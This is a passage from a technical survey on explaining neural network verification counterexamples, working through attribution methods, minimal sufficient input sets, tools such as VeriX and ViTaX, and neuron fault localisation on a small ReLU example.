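LIME fits its simple function g, usually linear, to altered versions z of the counterexample by minimising

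Σ_z π(z) · (m(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) gives more weight to versions closer to the counterexample and Ω(g) penalises a complicated g. The coefficients of g are the scores. LIME doesn't need the weights of the network, so an engineer can run it on the deployed system, rounding included. This is an advantage when the network uses low-precision numbers, because its output then changes in small jumps and has a slope of zero in between.

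LIME's scores depend on how it alters the input. If the changes are too small to affect the activation pattern, the fit is exact and the scores equal the gradient, which is (2, 2, 0) at A. For images, LIME usually switches whole patches off and on. Treating each of A's three inputs as a patch, with 0 as "off", gives eight combinations, and a linear fit that weights them equally produces scores of (0.75, 1, 0.25).

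The Shapley value of input i, its average effect over all the orders of adding the inputs, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over all sets of inputs that exclude i, and v(S) is the value of the margin when the inputs in S have their counterexample values. The remaining inputs need values too. SHAP, the most widely used tool for this, averages over background data, usually the training set, while a simpler version takes them from a single baseline. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values are complete. They also allow for every order in which the inputs could change, whereas integrated gradients moves them all together along one line.

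From the baseline (0, 0, 0), the Shapley values at A are also (0.75, 1, 0.25). They match the equally weighted LIME fit because no neuron in the example combines all three inputs, but in general the two would differ. x3 scores 0.25 even though it has no effect on y while x1 and x2 are at 1, because half of the orders raise x3 before x1, and raising x3 while x1 is still at 0 turns the second neuron on. Averaging over the whole allowed range instead of using one baseline gives about (0.69, 0.83, −0.02), which makes x3's score slightly negative.

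| Method | Scores at A | Scores at B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or LIME with very small changes | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Basic LRP | (2, 2, 0) | (0.5, 2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (−1/6, 2/3, 1) |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0) | (−0.75, 2, 0.25) |
| Shapley values from (0, 0, 0), or LIME with inputs on or off | (0.75, 1, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) |

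At B, the gradient and LRP rank x2 as the most important input, while Shapley values rank x3 first. Integrated gradients can rank either one first, depending on the baseline.

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of the inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each added input, so most tools estimate the values from samples. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses neural network verification to bound them. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups the subsets, bounds an input's contribution over each group by bound propagation, and splits groups until the bounds are tight enough. For x1 at A with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the contribution lies between −0.5 and 2 over all subsets. It lies between 1.5 and 2 for subsets that include x2, and between −0.5 and 0 for those that don't. Each group carries half of the total weight, so the score must lie between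 0.5 and 1. Splitting again on x3 gives exactly 0.75. The algorithm finishes without splitting on a linear network, and it can finish early on a ReLU network once each group lies within one activation pattern.

### Whether LIME can trace a violation through the network

Sbai's suggestion in *Model checking deep neural networks* that LIME could track the routes to a violation fails for standard LIME, and a second version of the running example proves it. Replace the first neuron with two others,

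p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2),

and compute the output as y = 2p + 2q + h2 − 2. For every allowed input, this network gives exactly the same y as the original. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so with the same altered versions of A it produces the same scores for both.

The two networks compute differently inside, though. In the original network, the neuron behind the violation at A is off for half of the allowed inputs and outputs 1 at A. In the second network, p is on for every allowed input except those with x1 = x2 = 0, and it outputs 2 at A. Any description of neurons or routes that fits one network is wrong for the other, so LIME's scores cannot contain such a description.

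An engineer could apply LIME to the hidden neurons' outputs instead of the inputs, but altering those outputs freely creates combinations that no input can produce. At A, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. h1 reaches 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1, which forces h2 to 0. If LIME raises h2 and leaves h1 at 1, it tests a state the network can never enter. LRP avoids this problem because it uses only the activations that occur at the counterexample, although its neuron scores still need testing.

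### How far a score predicts what the network will do

The problem with x1 at B is an instance of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from an attribution score about how a model responds when one input changes near a given example. They studied methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

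Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee better results than random guessing when used to tell whether a model's output rises or falls as one input increases. For example, if a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is right at most 20% of the time for some models whose output falls.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values of the input outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. For any local behaviour and any score, the proof constructs a model that has both by adjusting the model's behaviour far from the example until it produces the chosen score.

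A worst-case theorem does not show how often this happens, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a simple family of functions, a·xⁿ − x, where x is the only input and the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the score at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to random guessing. The experiments used ordinary test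 examples rather than counterexamples, but there is no obvious reason the scores would be more predictive for counterexamples.

The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient has no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects sensitivity to a feature if the changes are small enough. This fits the running example, where the slopes at B give the exact distance to safety in each direction. In a large network, many neurons may switch before the violation disappears, in which case the slopes at the counterexample are a poor guide to the change needed.

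An engineer with a counterexample can also run the network, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model many times on the question of interest. Setting x1 to 0 in B and running the network once corrects the mistake a reader could make from the negative score. Attribution scores on a counterexample are therefore best used as a quick way to choose which inputs to test first.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds more constructively. It proves that scoring features one by one fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that scoring groups of features can succeed. It says that Bilodeau and colleagues assume more complex functions, which seems to overstate the difference, since their construction needs only two linear pieces outside the neighbourhood. Group scores would still suit A, where the violation needs x1 and x2 together. Giving the pair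 a single score of 2 avoids a split that depends on the baseline.

A newer result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), is less relevant to a single counterexample. It concerns how features are ranked when they are strongly correlated and many different models fit the data equally well. It would matter to an engineer who retrained the network and expected the same ranking, but a verifier's counterexample belongs to one fixed network.

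### Irrelevant inputs with high Shapley values

At A, x3 receives a score of 0.25 even though it is irrelevant to the violation, which is a mild case of another problem. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose current values alone guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. The only such set for the violation at A is {x1, x2}.

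Their main example is a worse case, a decision tree with four features, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 only when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Holding features 2, 3 and 4 at 0 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 1, and no smaller set does so, which makes feature 1 irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the three relevant features each get −0.12. Feature 1 scores highly because, when the other features vary, the output can be 1 only if feature 1 is 0. At this input, however, the other features already rule out an output of 1.

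Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. When individual inputs are counted instead, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and had the largest score in about 0.2%. Misranking is therefore less common than the first two percentages suggest, at least for functions this small.

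*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges two possible criticisms: its four-feature functions are toy examples, and other definitions of Shapley values exist. Later results partly address the first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking occurs for Boolean functions with any number of variables. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show the same problem in models with numerical outputs, including ones whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. These proofs show that misleading cases exist in every such class of model, but not how often trained networks produce them.

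*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example in which a decisive feature scores zero. The model has two features and outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 if feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 if feature 2 is 1. At the input (1, 1), fixing feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1. But fixing it raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if feature 2 is free, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if feature 2 is fixed. These two effects cancel, so feature 1 scores 0, while feature 2 scores 0.25.

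Users of SHAP have defended it by pointing to its "demonstrated effectiveness" in published research and its tens of thousands of citations. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and reasonably reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. A better defence is that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. They divide the difference between this output and an average one among the features, and a feature can contribute to that difference without being needed to guarantee the output. But an engineer studying a violation usually wants to know what keeps the property broken, and relevance is closer to measuring that.

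Létoffé and colleagues combine the two ideas. They keep the Shapley formula but set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and to 0 otherwise, so irrelevant features always score 0. For violations in the running example, the scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0) at A and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at B, where the violation is guaranteed only if all three inputs keep their values. These scores need no baseline but require a proof for each set of inputs.

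Their tool, nuSHAP, avoids most of that work for complex models by checking the guarantee on a sample of inputs instead of all of them, so its scores for those models are not proofs about the network. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the top features match. The average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree on the small iris dataset and 0 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. The comparison covers only the top five features, so in an image with hundreds of pixels, two methods could pick neighbouring pixels of the same stroke and still score 0.

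VeriSHAP's exact bounds do not remove this problem, since the misrankings that Marques-Silva and Huang found also occur with exact values. With VeriSHAP, users can be certain that a strange score comes from how scores are defined and not from sampling error.

### Verification tools that already use attribution

VeriSHAP explains predictions rather than violations, and two other recent projects also combine attribution with verification for different purposes. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a tool that starts from an input the network classifies correctly, such as a stop sign, and a dangerous alternative named by the user, such as a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect a change towards that class. It then uses binary search to find the largest number of top-ranked pixels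 for which a verifier can still prove that small changes to them cannot make the network choose the dangerous class. In the paper's 16-feature example, the proof fails for the top 16 and the top 8 features and succeeds for the top 4, and the search stops at the top 5.

This explains why a property holds for those pixels. But the ranking compares two chosen classes, as the violation margin does, so the same idea could be used to rank the inputs of a counterexample. *Verifying Explanations for Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, applies verification to explanation functions to compare explanation methods.

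None of these three projects is designed to attribute a violation found by a verifier, though other researchers may have done so. VeriSHAP would need the least adaptation. Adding the subtraction layer makes the network's output the violation margin, so VeriSHAP's bounds apply to each input's share of that margin.

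## Proving which inputs produce the violation

Attribution scores indicate which inputs to examine but don't guarantee that those inputs produce the violation, which a verifier can prove. An engineer who suspects that x1 and x2 produce the violation at A can hold both at their counterexample values and have the verifier search every allowed value of x3 for one at which the network satisfies the property. If there is none, fixing x1 and x2 at those values is enough to keep the property violated, regardless of their attribution scores.

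### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let x be the counterexample, m the violation margin and D the set of allowed inputs. A set S of inputs is sufficient if

m(z) > 0 for every z in D that agrees with x on S.

A set S of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the counterexample x guarantees a violation, whatever values the other inputs take within their allowed ranges. The set of all inputs is always sufficient, because x violates the property, but it doesn't show which inputs matter. A useful explanation is a minimal sufficient set, which stops being sufficient if any input is removed.

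A set C of inputs is contrastive if

m(z) ≤ 0 for some z in D that agrees with x on every input outside C.

Changing only the inputs in C can then restore the property. A contrastive set is minimal if no smaller set inside it can do the same.

A set S of inputs is sufficient exactly when the remaining inputs do not form a contrastive set, so one query tests both. The engineer fixes the inputs in S at their counterexample values and uses the verifier to search for allowed values of the rest that satisfy the property, whereas a verifier usually searches for a violation. If the verifier proves that no such values exist, S is sufficient. If it finds some, S is not sufficient, and the inputs whose values differ from the counterexample form a contrastive set.

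The running example is small enough to work out the lowest output the verifier could reach in each case. The property holds whenever y is at most 1.

| Inputs held | Input freed | Lowest y at A | Lowest y at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | x3 | 2 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | x2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3 | x1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At A, the output stays at 2 as long as x1 and x2 keep their values, so {x1, x2} is sufficient. Changing either of them alone can restore the property, so every sufficient set must contain both, and {x1, x2} is the only minimal one. At B, changing any one of the three inputs can restore the property, so only the full set is sufficient. Some attribution scores conflict with these results, including the Shapley value of 0.25 for x3 at A and the negative integrated-gradients score for x1 at B.

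However, an explanation of this kind depends on the ranges in the precondition. At B, changing x1 alone restores the property only when x1 = 0, and y is then exactly 1. If the allowed range for x1 started at 0.01 instead of 0, no value of x1 would restore the property, and {x2, x3} would be sufficient. An engineer should replay any restored input whose output is exactly at the limit, as with any other borderline result.

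### The deletion algorithm

Testing every set of inputs is impractical, but finding one minimal sufficient set takes only one query per input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, introduced this approach for neural networks. They wanted to explain predictions, so their query asks whether the predicted class can change. For a violation, the steps are:

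1. Start with S as the set of all inputs.
2. Choose an input in S that the algorithm has not yet tested. Free it, along with any inputs already dropped, and hold the rest of S.
3. Ask the verifier for an allowed input that satisfies the property.
4. If none exists, drop the chosen input from S. Otherwise keep it and store the input that the verifier found.
5. Repeat until every input has had one test.

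Suppose the algorithm tests the inputs at A in order. With x1 free, the verifier can return (0, 1, 0.5), where y = 0.5, so x1 stays. With x2 free, it can return (1, 0, 0.5), where y = 0, so x2 stays too. With x3 free, the verifier proves that the property always fails, so the algorithm drops x3. The result is {x1, x2}, along with the two returned points, which show why x1 and x2 are in the set.

The algorithm never needs to test an input twice. Later queries free more inputs, so any change that restored the property earlier remains available.

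If the verifier times out on a query, the algorithm has to keep the input it was testing. The final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal, so the engineer shouldn't claim that an input kept because of a timeout is needed.

### Why the order matters, and how the two kinds of set fit together

A violation can have several minimal sufficient sets, and the order of the tests determines which one the algorithm finds. For example, suppose each input at B may move by at most 0.2 from its counterexample value. Both neurons stay on throughout this range, so y is linear. Lowering x1 or x3 by 0.2 reduces y by 0.2, and lowering x2 by 0.2 reduces y by 0.4. Restoring the property takes a reduction of 0.5.

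Lowering any single input isn't enough to remove the violation, and neither is lowering x1 and x3 together, but lowering x2 with either of the others is. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, and the minimal sufficient sets are {x2} and {x1, x3}. If the algorithm tests x2 last, it drops x1 and x3 and returns {x2}. If it tests x2 first, it drops x2 and returns {x1, x3}.

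In this example, each minimal sufficient set shares at least one input with each minimal contrastive set, and this is true in general. A set is sufficient exactly when no contrastive set lies wholly outside it, so it must share an input with every contrastive set. Such a set is called a hitting set. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets. Raymond Reiter proved a theorem of this form in 1987 for diagnosing faulty devices.

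Ignatiev and colleagues use hitting sets to find a sufficient set with the fewest inputs. Their second algorithm repeatedly proposes a smallest set that hits all the contrastive sets found so far, then tests it. At B with changes of up to 0.2, it starts with the empty set. The verifier might return (0.3, 0.8, 1), where y = 0.9, and this gives the contrastive set {x1, x2}. The algorithm then tries {x1}, and the verifier returns (0.5, 0.8, 0.8), where y is again 0.9. This adds the contrastive set {x2, x3}. The only single input in both sets is x2, and the verifier confirms that {x2} is sufficient.

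The search was short here because there are only three inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* notes that for general networks, finding a smallest set can take exponentially many verification queries, and each query is NP-hard. Most tools therefore find a minimal set instead and try to test the inputs in a good order.

### Causes in a counterexample

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) took a different approach for ordinary model checking in *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, where they mark the values in a failing run that caused the failure. They build on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event.

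Under Lewis's test, something is a cause if the effect would disappear without it. This test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Ignatiev and colleagues give the example of a model that takes two integers and outputs 2 if both are zero or less, and 1 otherwise. Suppose an output of 1 violates a property and the inputs are 3 and 2. Changing either number alone leaves the output at 1, so neither input counts as a cause under the test.

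Halpern and Pearl allow other variables to change first, provided that the effect remains. If the second number drops to 0, the output is still 1, but lowering the first number to 0 now changes it to 2. The first number is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. (The full definition has further conditions, which Halpern and Pearl have revised over time.)

Beer and colleagues apply this idea to the values of variables at each step of a run. In the example of the lift that moves with its door open, flipping either "moving" or "door open" in the last state would satisfy the formula on that run. Both values are causes, while the passenger's call is not. Finding the exact set of causes can be hard, so the tool computes an approximation in polynomial time. It marks the causes with red dots on the displayed run, and IBM included the tool in its verification platform RuleBase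 PE.

This tool would explain little about a network that makes a single decision. It examines only the run and the formula, and the formula y ≤ 1 mentions only y, so the tool would mark only the output. Finding causes among the inputs requires a causal model that includes the network's equations.

With those equations, x1 and x2 are causes of the violation at A and x3 is not, which agrees with the minimal sufficient set. Both numbers in the integer example are also causes, even though either one is enough there, while A needs x1 and x2 together. Sufficient sets distinguish the two cases because the integer example has two sets of one number each, and A has a single set of two inputs. Causal claims are easier to confirm, since a few runs of the network can show that a change removes the violation, while confirming that a set is sufficient requires a proof that no change to the other inputs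 would remove it.

### The first experiments on neural networks

Ignatiev and colleagues encoded their networks as mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. They wrote the incoming sum of each ReLU neuron as y − s, where y is the neuron's output and s is the sum's negative part. A variable that must be 0 or 1 forces either y or s to be zero.

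Ignatiev and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. With this encoding, the deletion algorithm took less than a second per explanation on average. The minimal sets contained about 60% of the features on average, and the smallest sets about 53%. For three datasets, the search for smallest sets did not finish within the 30-minute limit per dataset. They conclude that the small reduction in size hardly justifies the extra time.

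Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes on 16 issues. For one Republican, they found a minimal sufficient set of votes for each network. The sets differed and contained between three and five votes. A sufficient set explains one network, so a retrained network may need a different explanation for the same input.

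Images were much harder. On handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the deletion algorithm took 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the pixels, even though each network had to distinguish only two digits. The search for a smallest set of pixels never finished within an hour. When the algorithm tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the image and kept the bottom. The resulting explanation is correct, but it depends on the order of the tests as much as on the shape of the digit.

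### VeriX and VeriX+

These sets are so large partly because every free pixel could take any value. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) lets each free pixel change by at most a fixed amount ε. Its tool, VeriX, finds a minimal set of pixels such that no permitted change to the others alters the prediction. If the network outputs a number, the output must instead stay within a chosen distance δ of its original value.

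VeriX also orders the tests, starting with the pixels that least affect the network's confidence. To find them, it blanks or inverts each pixel separately and measures how much the confidence changes. In the example with changes of up to 0.2, this order leaves x2 until last and finds the smaller set. On handwritten digits with ε at 5%, VeriX kept 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 when it tested them in random order. Each explanation took about 175 seconds.

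For each pixel it keeps, VeriX stores the altered image that changed the prediction. These images help explain pixels that would otherwise look irrelevant. In one explanation of a handwritten "1", VeriX kept background pixels because white strokes there could turn the prediction into "8", "5" or "2".

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster tool that uses sampling to find parts of an input that almost guarantee the prediction. They overlaid Anchors' explanations for 100 digits with 1,000 other images each. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of the explanations. The table in *VERIX* lists 100% for VeriX, but VeriX's proof covers only changes of up to 5%, and the overlays can change a pixel by much more. The experiment shows that sampling can miss failures, but not that VeriX's explanations would pass the same test.

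VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, produces smaller explanations in less time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test of blanked pixels with bound propagation. The method lets one pixel at a time vary by up to ε and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. Pixels with the highest bounds have the least power to change the prediction, so VeriX+ tests them first.

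VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that all the pixels in a batch can vary together without changing the prediction, VeriX+ drops the whole batch. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and continues. The result is the same as testing the pixels one by one in the same order. A third change is to check the highest-scoring rival classes first, because they are the most likely to overtake the predicted class.

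| Network | VeriX: average size and time | VeriX+: average size and time |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |
| Aircraft taxiing, transformer | 150 pixels, 749 s | 91 pixels, 378 s |
| Film reviews, transformer | 20 tokens, 161 s | 15 tokens, 37 s |

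VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an older algorithm that adjusts the order during the search. It gave slightly smaller sets but usually took longer than the batch method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that VeriX+ does not yet scale to large language models, and that there is no consensus on whether smaller explanations are better. Other tools, such as FaVeX, aim to reduce the computation further. Some researchers have extended these methods to networks that make several decisions in sequence.

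### From a stable prediction to a violation

VeriX and VeriX+ explain why a prediction stays the same, whether or not it is correct, so an engineer could run either tool on a counterexample. If the network reads an altered "7" as "1", the tool returns a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, keep the answer at "1". These pixels are also sufficient for the violation, as long as the tool considers every change that the precondition allows. But the set may be larger than necessary, since the property would still fail if the answer changed from "1" to "9".

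The query for the violation should test whether "7" can regain the highest score. The verifier needs only one query for this, which requires "7" to score at least as high as every other digit. To prove instead that the answer stays "1", VeriX may have to check each of the nine other digits separately.

The permitted changes also differ, because VeriX centres them on the input it explains, here the counterexample, while a robustness property centres them on the original image. An engineer explaining a violation of that property should therefore let free pixels take any value the property allows. Allowing only smaller changes around the counterexample can give a shorter explanation, but that explanation proves less.

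The VeriX+ results include the closest available measurements for violations. Wu and colleagues computed explanations for a normally trained digit network with ε at 5%, using both ordinary images and images altered to fool the network, and separated correct from incorrect predictions.

| Images | Pixels kept, correct predictions | Pixels kept, incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 177 | 399 |
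| Altered to fool the network | 466 | 562 |

The altered images that the network misclassified are similar to a verifier's counterexamples, and their explanations contained 72% of the 784 pixels. This is probably because many of these images lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes to a few free pixels can change the network's answer. A counterexample with a larger margin might therefore have a shorter explanation. Training the network on altered images only slightly shortened the explanations for the misclassified ones, to 536 pixels.

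Wu and colleagues did not run the query for the violation itself. With the same permitted changes, the smallest set sufficient for the violation can't be larger than the smallest set that preserves the wrong answer, but these results don't show how much smaller it would be. Explanations of violations may also benefit less from the batch method. Wu and colleagues note that the method helps most when explanations are small, because it then drops many pixels at a time.

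### Which changes to the original input were needed

For a robustness violation, the engineer also has the original input and can ask more narrowly which of the changes that turned it into the counterexample were needed to produce the violation.

The simplest method is to undo the changes one at a time and run the network. If the violation remains, the change was unnecessary. This requires no verifier, but it can give misleading results because one change may cancel out another.

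Undoing a counterexample's changes one at a time can keep a change that the violation doesn't need. Suppose the original input to the running example is (0.6, 0.7, 0.6), where y = 0.6, and the counterexample is (0.3, 1, 1), where y = 1.3. If the engineer undoes the change to x3 first, y falls to 0.9 and the property holds, so the engineer puts that change back. Undoing the change to x1 leaves the property violated, but undoing the change to x2 as well makes it hold again, so the engineer keeps the changes to x2 and x3. However, changing only x2 in the original input gives (0.6, 1, 0.6), where y = 1.2, which violates the property. The change to x3 was necessary only while x1 was also changed.

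A verifier can apply a stricter test of whether some of the changed inputs are enough to produce the violation. The engineer fixes those inputs at their counterexample values and lets the others take any value between the original and the counterexample. The verifier then checks whether the property can hold anywhere in that range. Here, fixing x2 alone is not enough, because the property holds when x1 drops to 0.3 and x3 stays at 0.6. Fixing x2 and x3 is enough, because y is then 1 + x1, which is at least 1.3.

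Both answers are useful, but they mean different things. The change to x2 is enough to violate the property if x1 and x3 keep their original values. The changes to x2 and x3 together are enough however much of the change to x1 remains. An engineer should state which of these two results they are reporting.

### Explanations aimed at a dangerous class

An explanation from VeriX has to rule out every other class, so it may include many pixels that only prevent a less dangerous mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as "no passing". Wang and colleagues' tool, ViTaX, considers only the dangerous class that the user names.

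ViTaX's guarantee is the reverse of sufficiency. VeriX returns pixels to hold fixed, while ViTaX returns pixels that can change by up to ε without the dangerous class scoring above the correct one. Wang and colleagues call this a semifactual, or "even if", explanation. The guarantee does not cover changes to other pixels or cases where a third class wins.

This difference makes the reported results hard to compare. On traffic signs, ViTaX returned 31 features on average in 47 seconds, while VeriX returned 765 in 1,536 seconds. On handwritten digits, the figures were 121 features in 12 seconds for ViTaX and 472 in 700 seconds for VeriX. A small set from ViTaX can mean that the network is fragile, because the proof failed as soon as a few more pixels could change. Wang and colleagues present the smaller sets as an advantage, though they also note that a robust network produces a large set and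 that an empty one is a warning sign.

Wang and colleagues also kept the returned features fixed and replaced the rest of each image with parts of images from the dangerous class. On traffic signs, the network avoided the dangerous class in 70% of trials with ViTaX's features and in 93% with VeriX's. This difference fits the two guarantees, since only VeriX is designed to find features that keep the prediction unchanged.

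ViTaX is fast because it uses binary search to find the longest list of top-ranked features that passes the proof. This takes about log2(n) queries for n features, instead of one per feature. Wang and colleagues also ran it on networks with up to 694,000 parameters in about a minute per image. For these networks, they used a solver called CP-Star, which comes from research on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the results may not be as certain as an exhaustive proof.

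To explain a violation with this method, the engineer would start from the counterexample and make the correct class the target. If the network classifies a "7" as a "1", the verifier would try to prove that "1" still scores higher than "7" while the top-ranked pixels change. This would prove that the violation persists, because the network can't output "7" while any other digit scores higher. ViTaX ranks pixels only by their effect on the target's score. Ranking them by the slope of the violation margin would work better here, because some pixels raise both scores.

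At B, with changes of up to 0.2, this search would rank x2 first. Changing x2 alone can't restore the property, but changing x2 and x1 can, so the longest list that passes the proof would contain only x2. Adding the next input in the ranking to that list forms a contrastive set, in this case {x1, x2}. For a classifier, the engineer would still have to check that the correct class then scores higher than every other class, not just the one in the comparison.

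## Locating the neurons responsible

A sufficient set of inputs explains a violation in terms of the network's inputs alone. An engineer who wants to change the network also needs to know which neurons turned those inputs into a bad output. A neuron may be considered responsible because it contributes to the output at the counterexample, because it tends to be active when the network fails, or because changing it removes the violation. Each of these criteria needs its own test, and the same neuron can meet one criterion but not another.

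### How much each neuron contributes at the counterexample

In *Model checking deep neural networks*, Sbai suggests that LRP could score individual neurons by their contributions to the output. At A, the output is 2, all of it from h1. At B, the output is 1.5, with 1 from h1 and 0.5 from h2.

In the last hidden layer, a neuron's score is its value times its weight to the output. For a classifier, this weight is the neuron's weight to the wrong class minus its weight to the correct one, so the score measures the neuron's share of the violation margin.

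Each of these last-layer scores also equals the amount the output would fall if that neuron gave 0 instead, because the output is a plain sum. The margin at B is 0.5. Setting h1 to 0 would lower the output by 1, more than enough to remove the violation, and setting h2 to 0 would lower it by 0.5, just enough.

The prediction can fail for earlier layers. Suppose a neuron u has the value 1 and feeds two later neurons, v = ReLU(u) and w = ReLU(1 − u), and the output is v + w. Only v is active, so LRP traces the whole output of 1 back through v to u. But if u dropped to 0, v would become 0, w would become 1, and the output would still be 1. Relevance shows how a neuron contributed to the output in this run, which may not match how the output would change without that neuron.

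### Neurons that are active when the network fails

Software testers have a standard way to narrow down the location of a bug: they run many tests, count how often each statement runs in failing and in passing tests, and inspect the statements most closely associated with failure. In a neural network, every neuron's computation runs on every input, so the counts must track something other than execution. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, count a hidden neuron as active when its output exceeds a threshold.

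Let F and P be the numbers of failing and passing runs, and let AF and AP be the numbers of those runs in which the neuron is active. *DeepFault* borrows several "suspiciousness" formulas from software testing, including

Tarantula = (AF/F) / (AF/F + AP/P)

Ochiai = AF / √(F · (AF + AP)).

The running example uses 480 inputs spread evenly over the allowed range, 70 of which violate the property. A neuron counts as active when its output is above 0.

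| Neuron | Active, fails | Active, passes | Inactive, fails | Inactive, passes | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 70 | 170 | 0 | 240 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| h2 | 20 | 220 | 50 | 190 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Tarantula gives a score of 0.5 to a neuron whose activity is unrelated to failure. Neuron h2 scores 0.35, so it looks less suspicious than an unrelated neuron, even though B depends on it. This happens because most violations have A's activation pattern and therefore affect the score more than the others do.

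The Tarantula score also depends on the activation threshold. If h1 counts as active only above 0.5, it is active in 60 of the failing runs and none of the passing ones, so its score rises from 0.71 to 1.

Eniser and colleagues tested three networks for handwritten digits and three for small photographs. For each network, they picked the most suspicious neurons, then altered correctly classified images to increase those neurons' outputs, changing each pixel by at most 10% of its range. On a digit network with five layers of 30 neurons, they targeted one neuron at a time. Accuracy on the altered images fell to between 16% and 26%, depending on the suspiciousness formula, compared with 59% when they targeted randomly chosen neurons. The random neurons came from a similar mix of layers, so the difference isn't just due to later layers having more influence.

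On the photographs, a third formula, D*, did no better than random choice. With ten neurons in one of these networks, accuracy was 16% for Ochiai and 20% for Tarantula, but about 90% for D*. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that Ochiai and a related formula, Barinel, often flag the same neurons, while Tarantula flags different ones, particularly in convolutional networks.

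This experiment shows that exciting the suspicious neurons can cause new errors, but not that those neurons caused the original ones. Testing that would require changing the neurons and checking whether the original errors disappear. An engineer could also treat a model checker's counterexamples as failing runs in the formulas. But the checker does not sample violations at random, so the scores could reflect its search order, as with the counts in *FANNet*.

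### Removing one neuron at a time

The direct test of whether a violation needs a neuron is to set the neuron's output to 0 and run the network again. In the running example, this gives:

| Change | Output at A | Output at B | Largest output anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| h1 removed | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h2 removed | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without h1, y equals h2, which never exceeds 1, so the property holds everywhere. Removing h2 removes the violation at B, where y drops to exactly 1, but leaves A unchanged. It eliminates only 10 of the 70 violations in the earlier table, so h2 is necessary for counterexample B but not for the violation as a whole.

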